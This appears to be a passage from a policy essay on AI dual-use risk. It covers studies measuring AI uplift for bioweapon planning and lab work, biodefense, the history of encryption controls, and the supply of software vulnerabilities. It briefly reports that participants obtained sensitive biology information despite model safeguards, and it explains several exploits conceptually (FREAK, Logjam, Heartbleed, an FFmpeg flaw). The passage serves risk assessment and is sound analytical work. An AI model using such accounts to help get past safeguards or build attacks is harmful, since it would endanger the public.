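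In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether 57 novices could use this knowledge to solve difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, which suggests that the novices could have got more out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

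Developers have also tested their own models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use a Claude model without safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, gives the uplift as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7-fold for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. The institute lists no human uplift trials for the other six developers it covers.

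A written test can show that someone has a better plan, but not whether they could carry it out. The AI developer Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus with either its new Beam model or Kimi K3, an earlier Chinese model, to see whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the exercise did not measure laboratory skill, tacit knowledge, troubleshooting or access to materials and equipment, and could not establish whether the plans would work. The sample was also too small for a statistically significant result.

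### What AI adds in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial by the research group Active Site. Two laboratory trials in 2025 had only eight and ten participants. This one had 153, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to deliver genes. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

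Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further on average, with a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

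The result still surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Forty percent of the AI users never uploaded an image to the model. During the study, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

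A researcher at METR, an AI evaluation group, was a senior author on the trial and has written about why laboratory results and written tests differ (METR, 2026). A trial measures a model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it, and many people are slow to learn how. It might therefore underestimate what a determined user could do after months of practice. The trial cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The researcher proposes a new trial about every six months, since written tests alone no longer show that a model is safe.

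Hong and colleagues also list ways their trial differed from a real attempt. They supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and they let participants practice the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. These choices probably made the work easier.

A second look at the records attributed more of the failures to bad advice, though a lack of tacit knowledge had seemed a natural explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the AI users' conversations and notebooks for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. They focused on one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had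 failed in the hands-on work. But many had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked.

The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore up to 12 in 29 (41%), not 12 in 56 (21%). If all 60 AI users who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. However, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so part of what looked like a lasting barrier was a fault of the models available that summer.

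### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safeguards. The cards for Anthropic's strongest models contain the most detailed later evidence on planning, but Anthropic is judging its own products, and none of the trials took place in a laboratory.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise to write, with AI help, a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used the new model averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol contained two. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and it stressed that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to carry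 out.

The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. A peaceful exercise, in which six pairs of biologists and AI experts designed a defense against an imaginary crop disease, produced a more worrying result. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. The pairs did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of replacing scarce experts in weapons development, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

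When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of team. In a separate test, scientists on Anthropic's staff who were not weapons specialists produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible. The model's advice was overoptimistic and sometimes included guessed figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch the errors, while others built on them. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed this assessment, urged Anthropic to run more tests with people and to commission independent tests.

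OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a whole design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

People with training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that worried the company. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses these cases and the lack of legal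 safeguards. No published trial has measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with dangerous laboratory work, and METR expects such a trial to be much harder to run than the one with novices.

### Whether missing skill will remain a barrier

One argument that this barrier is temporary is that many people have already crossed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology in 2022 and that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer organisms. They object to using "tacit knowledge" for everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. Basic manual techniques take days or weeks to learn, recognizing common problems takes weeks or months, and expert judgment takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that some misuse would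 need only the easier skills, so a country that relies on inexperience for its security takes a serious risk.

Technology could reduce the need for skill further. Novices in the Active Site trial preferred video to text, and a model that watches people work and corrects them as they go would combine the benefits of both. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do biological design work on their own, which lets people use specialized software that was previously beyond them. GPT-5 proposed improvements to a standard laboratory procedure in a project by OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, and the researchers tested them in experiments (Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology*). If robots eventually do the physical work as well, a user may need hardly any skill.

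The case that the barrier will last rests on the harder kinds of knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo employed trained scientists, and the Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had help from people who had done the work before. They still struggled with organisms that behaved unexpectedly, poor communication and bad decisions by leaders. A model that gives correct instructions for a known procedure doesn't solve these problems. The errors in the Mythos 5.1 tests suggest that using a model well still takes some expertise, and someone who lacks the expertise to notice a model's bad advice can't get that expertise from the model. A secret project also lacks the help that a biology student gets from colleagues, suppliers and teachers.

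On present evidence, the first case is stronger for routine skill and the second for expert judgment. Better models already seem to be solving the novices' errors in choosing materials. There is less reason to expect fast progress on failures that nobody has documented, because models have little to learn from. But the need for expert judgment may also become less of a barrier, and automated laboratories would speed that up by letting models learn from their own experiments.

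Automation might create a new obstacle, because companies that run experiments for remote customers could screen them and their requests, much as DNA manufacturers do. The main constraint would then be a service that governments could regulate, rather than personal skill, which no government controls. This would help only while the equipment remained so expensive that a few companies owned most of it.

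The bottleneck test also gives a rough idea of how much the overall danger would grow if the skill barrier fell. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future version of the Active Site trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. One possible reading is that a share s of the risk grows fivefold while the rest stays the same. The total then grows by a factor of 1 + 4s, which equals 2 if s is 25%. On this reading, the forecasters thought that about three quarters of the danger came from accidents, states and skilled people, or depended on steps that AI would not make easier.

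A doubling is still serious, particularly since the Active Site result brought forecasters closer to agreement but did not show how good later models would be. It would also add to any increase from experts who use AI to work faster. As with the H5N1 experiments, wider access would raise the danger unless defenses improve.

### Whether defenses can catch up

Attackers may keep the advantage because some pathogens spread by themselves. Suppose health officials notice an outbreak at 100 cases, and the number of cases doubles every five days. If nothing slowed the spread, cases would double 20 times in 100 days, reaching about 100 million. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, has set 100 days as its target for producing a vaccine against a new threat, and no one has yet come close. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the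 first Western countries authorized a vaccine that December. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

AI may speed up vaccine design, but that was already the fast part of developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer about two months after the virus's genetic sequence appeared. Most of the remaining time went into trials and manufacturing, and then billions of people had to be vaccinated. An attacker chooses the pathogen and when to release it, so the defender would start late even if both sides had the same AI.

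The argument for defense is that people can prepare without knowing which pathogen will come. A well-fitting respirator filters out airborne particles whether they carry flu or a new pathogen. Ventilation, air filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light remove or kill many kinds of microbes in indoor air. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater and notice an outbreak before many people see a doctor. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI is changing how public health agencies build such surveillance systems.

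These measures can stop an epidemic without blocking every infection. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. If R is 3, a measure that halves transmission lowers it to 1.5, and the outbreak still grows. A second, independent measure that also halves transmission lowers it to 0.75. Each round of infections is then smaller than the last, and 100 initial cases would lead to about 400 in total. Missile defense is different because every missile that gets through destroys its target.

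Slowing an outbreak also gives vaccine makers time. If cases doubled every 20 days instead of every five, the same 100 initial cases would grow to 3,200 in 100 days. General protection and vaccines therefore work best together, because general protection can slow the spread enough for vaccines to arrive before most of the harm is done.

This optimistic case holds only for diseases that spread from person to person, and only if the equipment is in place before the attack. Pathogens such as anthrax rarely spread this way, so lowering R doesn't help the people they reach directly, though clean air and quick treatment can. Factories can't produce enough respirators for a country in the week after an outbreak begins, and few building owners will pay for cleaner air to guard against an attack that may never happen. They may pay for it because the same equipment reduces ordinary colds and flu.

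Clean indoor air could become the same kind of defense as clean water. Cholera and typhoid once killed large numbers of people in Europe and North America. The microbes that cause them still exist, but filtration and chlorine made large outbreaks rare there, whichever microbe entered the supply. This protection depends on engineers running the treatment plants every day, and the diseases return where war or neglect shuts the plants down. Bringing clean air to most buildings would take decades and a good deal of money.

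AI advice spreads in months, so for some years people will probably get biological help faster than buildings get protection. In the meantime, screening, restrictions on models and police work have to limit the risk. Different attackers also call for different measures. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis that sets out nine layers of defense. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can usually get both, so other governments have to deter it. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends restricting abilities that favor attackers while strengthening defenses, and warns against using resilience as an excuse to neglect prevention.

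Today's safety depends partly on a lack of skilled attackers, and that is the part most likely to be temporary. Pathogens will always be able to copy themselves, and one person's misuse could always harm millions. The amount of harm depends on how easily infections spread through the places where people live and work, and societies can change those places if they are willing to maintain the changes.

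## Encryption: controls on software that could be copied

Encryption software is the closest earlier case to an open-weight AI model, because it consists entirely of information and anyone with a copy can use it and pass it on. Building a virus, by contrast, requires physical DNA, which a manufacturer can refuse to sell. During the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of encryption software because officials feared that criminals and hostile states would use it to protect their messages from wiretaps.

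Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, which is a number, can read it. People once had to agree on a secret key in advance, which was practical for embassies but not for strangers. Public-key encryption gives each person two linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the private key can unscramble it. In RSA, a widely used system, the published key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who works out the two primes can calculate the private key. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but known methods of recovering them from a large enough product are too slow to be practical.

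Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, developed the idea of public-key encryption in secret from 1970 onward. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, published it independently in 1976, so GCHQ's lead lasted about six years.

### Software on the munitions list

American export rules listed encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and missiles, so a company needed a license to sell it abroad. The government readily approved only weak versions. As Green (2015) explains in *Attack of the week*, exported RSA keys could be at most 512 bits long. For ciphers in which both sides share one key, the usual limit was 40 bits.

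A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one by trial in about eight days, using spare time on some 120 computers. A longer key adds almost no work for its user, but each extra bit doubles the work of trying every value. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, therefore takes 2⁸⁸ times as long to search for. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take 176 years for that search to become as easy as Doligez's.

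The export limits did little to stop foreigners from getting strong encryption. Green notes that they could easily get around the checks on downloads or write the software themselves. RSA Security, an American company, eventually hired developers abroad because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. Copies soon reached other countries. In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license. They closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed the source code as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan into a computer. The State Department made the same odd distinction in the case of Phil Karn, an engineer who could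 export a textbook containing encryption code but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

With the Clipper chip, the government tried to keep its access to messages instead of stopping the spread of encryption. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that phone makers voluntarily install the chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. It encrypted calls strongly, but two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a court order could combine the halves. Each chip therefore also sent a block of data containing that call's key in a form the government could unlock. The receiving chip would not work unless a 16-bit checksum in the block was valid.

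Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the 16-bit checksum was too short. A user could try made-up blocks until one passed, which took 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on the prototype Blaze tested. The user could then use the strong encryption without giving the police a usable key. The delay made this awkward for phone calls, and a longer checksum would have made it impractical. But criminals could also avoid Clipper by using PGP. Few people bought the phones, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

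Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained that speech. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The case added to the pressure for reform but left no binding appellate precedent.

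Software companies also complained about lost foreign sales. The Commerce Department took over the controls in 1996 and loosened them for mass-market and open-source software in 2000, according to the timeline in Heninger's *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor credit court rulings and executive action with ending the restrictions. They cite this history in warning that emergency powers over AI could become permanent, and they point out that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

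### What faded and what stayed

The government's lead over the public was temporary, and the controls could only have prolonged it. The loss of access to some messages is lasting, because a sound cipher keeps out anyone without the key, including both a thief and a detective with a warrant, and better engineering cannot make it block only the thief. Letting the detective in requires another key or a deliberate weakness, which a thief might also find.

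This durability depends on calculations that seem to be hard, though no one has proved that they are. A large quantum computer would break RSA, for example, which is why the US government published replacement standards in 2024. Such a breakthrough would mostly expose old messages, because people could switch to new ciphers.

Governments can also regain a lead for a while. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a state could break a common type of 1024-bit key with hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars. But defenders can easily end that lead, because doubling the key length to 2048 bits makes the main computation about a billion times harder.

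### How much the police lost

The FBI calls its loss of access "going dark". James Comey, then its director, campaigned on the issue from 2014, when Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default. American courts publish yearly counts of wiretaps that encountered encryption, which partially check the FBI's claim.

For years, wiretap counts gave Comey little support. The Mercatus Center (2016) found that encryption had stopped investigators from reading messages in only 15 of the 32,539 wiretaps reported between 2001 and 2014. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) reported that cases involving encryption fell in 2015. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* shows a very different picture.

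| Period | Wiretaps authorized | Wiretaps that met encryption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 | 0.5% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% |

The share rose nearly a hundredfold in ten years. Investigators also became much less able to get past the encryption they met, failing in about 10% of encrypted cases between 2001 and 2014 but in 93% (486 of 525) in 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported similar figures for 2024, with 533 failures in 608 encrypted cases. The Intercept's skepticism was reasonable in 2016, but later evidence no longer supports it.

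PGP had been free since 1991, but most criminals, like most other people, didn't bother with it because it was hard to use. That changed when companies made encryption automatic. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys, for about a billion people. Someone judging the danger in 2001 would have concluded that it had passed or had never been real.

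The counts are rough. Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping* quotes a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study that found prosecutors may each interpret the reporting form differently. Prosecutors also filed no data on 329 of the wiretaps that judges authorized in 2025. Excluding those wiretaps, the encrypted share would be about 37%. The counts understate the problem if investigators no longer request wiretaps they expect to be useless. That may be one reason the total number of wiretaps has fallen by 58% since 2015, though the report attributes the latest drop partly to a cleared backlog at the Drug Enforcement Administration.

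Investigators may still be able to solve a case when encryption prevents a wiretap from working. They can learn who called whom and when, search seized phones, recruit informants, and get copies of messages that people have backed up without end-to-end encryption. In 2020 French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and read messages as users sent them. The FBI secretly ran a similar service called Anom, which led to more than 800 arrests in 2021.

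In the best-known American dispute, the FBI asked a court in 2016 to make Apple write software to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Here too there was another way in, and the bureau withdrew its request after an outside company got into the phone. Two years later it admitted that it had overstated the number of phones it could not open. It had cited about 7,800, but the true figure was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000.

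These methods only partly make up for the loss. Breaking into phones is slow and expensive, and it often depends on software flaws that manufacturers try to fix. End-to-end encryption also prevents messaging companies from scanning messages on their servers for images of child sexual abuse, and wiretap counts don't measure that loss. The fear of the 1990s was therefore partly justified. Police have permanently lost a useful source of evidence, but they can still investigate people who use encryption.

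### Weak keys that outlived the rules

The 40-bit and 512-bit limits damaged security long after the government dropped them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first use a protocol now called TLS to agree on a cipher. Its designers included weak "export-grade" options so that American products could work with the versions sold abroad. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these options, but many websites kept accepting them.

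In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the connection, such as a café's Wi-Fi, changes the browser's request for strong RSA into a request for the export version. The website replies with a 512-bit key. A bug made many browsers accept this key, although they had not asked for it. The attacker then factors the key and can read or alter everything the two sides send. Green reports that the cryptographer Nadia Heninger could factor such a key in about 7.5 hours for $104 in rented computing. Many servers used the same key until they restarted, so factoring it once could expose many visitors.

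When the researchers announced the attack, 36.7% of the servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted the weak keys, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). Among HTTPS sites in the million most popular domains, the share was 9.6%. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the FBI's tip line and the NSA, which had wanted weak export keys.

Logjam, announced two months later, attacked the method of agreeing on a secret key that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. Both sides know a prime p and a number g. One side picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p, and the other does the same with a secret number b. Each can then calculate the remainder for gᵃᵇ, which becomes their shared key. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 3 and b = 7, they send 10 and 17 and both arrive at 14. An eavesdropper must find the power of 5 that leaves a remainder of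 10, which is easy when the prime is 23 but very hard when it is hundreds of digits long.

Most of that work depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it. Adrian and colleagues spent a week computing on a 512-bit prime and could then break individual connections in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the 539,000 secure sites among the top million domains accepted export-grade keys, and 92% of those sites used one of two primes. Programmers built the more common prime into Apache, a popular web server program, in 2005, five years after the export rules were relaxed.

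These percentages count exposed sites, not attacks, and an attacker still needed a position on the network between browser and website. Software makers responded quickly. In Censys's scans, the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates soon fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, mainly because a few large companies that deliver content for many websites changed their settings. The share among popular domains had fallen only to 8.5%. The old ciphers caused more trouble in March 2016, when another attack, DROWN, affected 25% of popular sites, by Heninger's count.

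Export-grade keys were supposed to be weak enough for the NSA to break but too strong for almost anyone else. That gap was bound to close, because the cost of breaking a key of fixed length keeps falling. FREAK and Logjam don't prove Green's conclusion that backdoors are "never worth it", because both attacks exploited short keys, and a system that gave police access could use long ones. Its main weak point would then be the people and computers that controlled the access.

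### Built-in access after Salt Typhoon

American phone companies already run such a system. A 1994 law, CALEA, requires them to build in a way for police to carry out wiretaps. In 2024 officials discovered that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and other carriers, in a campaign that Microsoft named Salt Typhoon. China denied involvement. The hackers took call records, listened to some targets' live calls and reached the systems that handle court-ordered surveillance, according to NBC Washington's *US officials urge Americans to use encrypted apps amid unprecedented cyberattack*. The breach shows that lawful-access systems can themselves become targets, though it doesn't prove that the hackers got in through them.

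In December 2024 American officials responded by recommending the technology that their predecessors had tried to restrict. *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024), from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, told senior officials and politicians to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications". The FBI changed its position less. An FBI official recommended "responsibly managed encryption", and the bureau has long favored encryption that lets companies comply with a warrant.

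Other governments are still seeking access. In November 2026 a British tribunal confirmed that the government had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read data in its online storage service, iCloud (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple had withdrawn its strongest iCloud encryption from British users in February 2025. The government later narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and Apple is challenging the narrower demand too (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). In the first half of 2027 the tribunal will consider whether the order is lawful.

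The British government argues that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home and should be able to do the same online. The comparison is legally fair but technically weaker, because a company that can open one customer's account can usually open everyone's, while police can break down one door without affecting the neighbors' locks.

Canada's Bill C-22, on lawful access to communications, was before a Senate committee in early November. The government says the bill requires no backdoors and lets companies refuse demands that would create a systemic vulnerability, according to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). Critics are unconvinced, and Signal has threatened to leave the country. Global News' *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill* describes similar threats from other companies. Large technology firms were still pressing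 for changes in mid-November, according to MobileSyrup's *Tech orgs push back on Canadian bill that weakens encryption* (2026). The European Union has postponed the question by extending its rules for voluntary scanning of messages until 2028 while exempting end-to-end encrypted apps (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)).

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

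Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a plot, but somebody still has to carry out the crime, which gives investigators another chance to catch them. General-purpose AI can also act, so an AI agent might find a flaw in a hospital's network and break in through it. So the limited harm from unrestricted access to encryption is weak evidence that unrestricted access to a model that can do this would be safe.

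When everyone has strong encryption, everyone's messages are safer from thieves, but giving everyone a hacking tool doesn't automatically protect them.

AI offers governments some means of control that PGP did not. PGP fit on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer, while the largest open-weight models need expensive chips. A company that keeps a model's parameters private can also watch for misuse and close accounts, whereas Zimmermann could not control a copy of PGP once someone had downloaded it. Those controls weaken as models with the same abilities become cheaper to run.

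But an old AI model may also become less dangerous, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. A strong cipher from the 1990s doesn't weaken in this way, and police may still be unable to read messages encrypted with a well-chosen PGP key from that decade.

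## Whether the supply of software flaws runs out

How long AI bug-finding stays dangerous depends largely on whether searching uses up the supply of software flaws or new code keeps replenishing it.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that weakens its security. One example from 2014, Heartbleed, was in OpenSSL, which many websites use for encryption. A visitor's computer could send the server a short message and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the message's stated length against its actual length, so someone who sent one character and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back that character plus whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords.

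An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a program that sends these false messages. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no public fix, named for the number of days the software's maker has known about it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, stress that many bugs are not vulnerabilities and that attackers can't exploit some vulnerabilities, for example because they can't reach the faulty code.

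### Early measurements

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made one of the first attempts to measure whether finding flaws uses them up. Suppose that a program starts with N flaws, nobody adds more, and each remaining flaw is equally likely to turn up next. The number found per month should then fall along the curve

N × b × e^(−bt),

where t is the program's age and b is the share of the remaining flaws that people find each month. Rescorla looked for this decline in a public database from May 2003, using one version each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. None showed a convincing one. Rescorla also grouped flaws from many programs by the year in which they first appeared, and only those from 1999 clearly became rarer with age. Each of the four programs had only 39 to 111 recorded flaws, so a slow decline could have escaped notice, and Rescorla concluded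 only that the data could not rule out a constant rate.

A constant rate would weaken the case for publishing flaws at all. Publication lets users install a fix, but it also tells criminals how to attack everyone who doesn't. Let C_pub be the damage from attacks after publication, and C_priv the extra damage if criminals find the flaw first and use it in secret. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

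p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub,

where p is the chance that criminals would otherwise have found the flaw themselves. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 80%. When flaws are so numerous that searching barely reduces them, p is probably much lower.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found that reports of old flaws declined in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long given priority to security. They traced each of the 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years to the version of the code where it first appeared. The version of May 1998 already contained 62% of them. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two thirds of all the flaws in the 1998 version by the end. The decline was slow,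 since half of the original flaws that people found had lasted more than two and a half years. Nobody had recorded how hard people were searching, so the fall in reports might partly reflect less effort.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. The number of known flaws per million lines of code fell in both programs. But the code added in later versions was not reliably safer than the code added earlier, so the improvement came mainly from repairing old code. The newest versions may also look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws. And if a program doubles in size while its flaws per line halve, it still has as many flaws as before.

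### Sparse or dense

The number of flaws matters as well as the trend. In 2014 Dan Geer, a computer security expert, proposed that the US government buy the zero-days on the market and have them all fixed. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, explained why the value of fixing flaws depends on how many there are. If flaws are sparse, each repair leaves noticeably fewer for enemies to find, but if they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, and fixing what the Americans find will hardly slow the Chinese down.

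Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but still wanted to fix almost all of those the government found. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so two people searching separately may well find the same one. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) gave a third answer, that well-studied programs such as OpenSSL and Chrome have few flaws and fixing those improves security, but the world contains an enormous amount of other code that changes quickly.

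Ablon and Bogart measured how often different people find the same flaw, using a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half.

These figures fit the view that flaws are plentiful, but Ablon and Bogart note that flaws might instead be very hard to find. The collection they studied may also have been unusual. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry more about rival spies finding them and telling nobody. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, which sells exploits, put the average life closer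 to one year.

Overlap can also give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, much as biologists use two catches to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total near 100. If only two were on both lists, the estimate would be 1,000. The estimate is too low when both teams use similar tools, because they will find the same flaws however many others exist.

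AI probably makes such overlap more common. If attackers and defenders search with similar models, p in Rescorla's formula rises toward 1. Publishing a flaw with its fix is then worthwhile whenever secret attacks would do any extra damage. Rescorla's reasons for doubting the value of finding and publishing flaws are therefore much weaker now, even if the supply of flaws never runs out.

### Fuzzers and safer languages

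People used fuzzers to find bugs automatically before they used AI. A fuzzer feeds a program huge amounts of random or slightly altered input and watches for crashes. In 1990 researchers at the University of Wisconsin reported that random input crashed at least a quarter of the standard Unix tools they tried. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, recall that when fuzzers were first widely used, some people feared that attackers would find flaws faster. Attackers did, but defenders gained more, because they could run fuzzers constantly on their own code. By May 2025 OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that fuzzes important open-source software, had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

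Fuzzers, which test software with randomly changed inputs, can exhaust only the flaws those inputs trigger. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. The program divides each frame of video into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets that number, and the program writes to memory it shouldn't. Real frames have a handful of slices, and random changes are very unlikely to produce 65,536. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganized the code. Changes to code can therefore turn old mistakes into new flaws.

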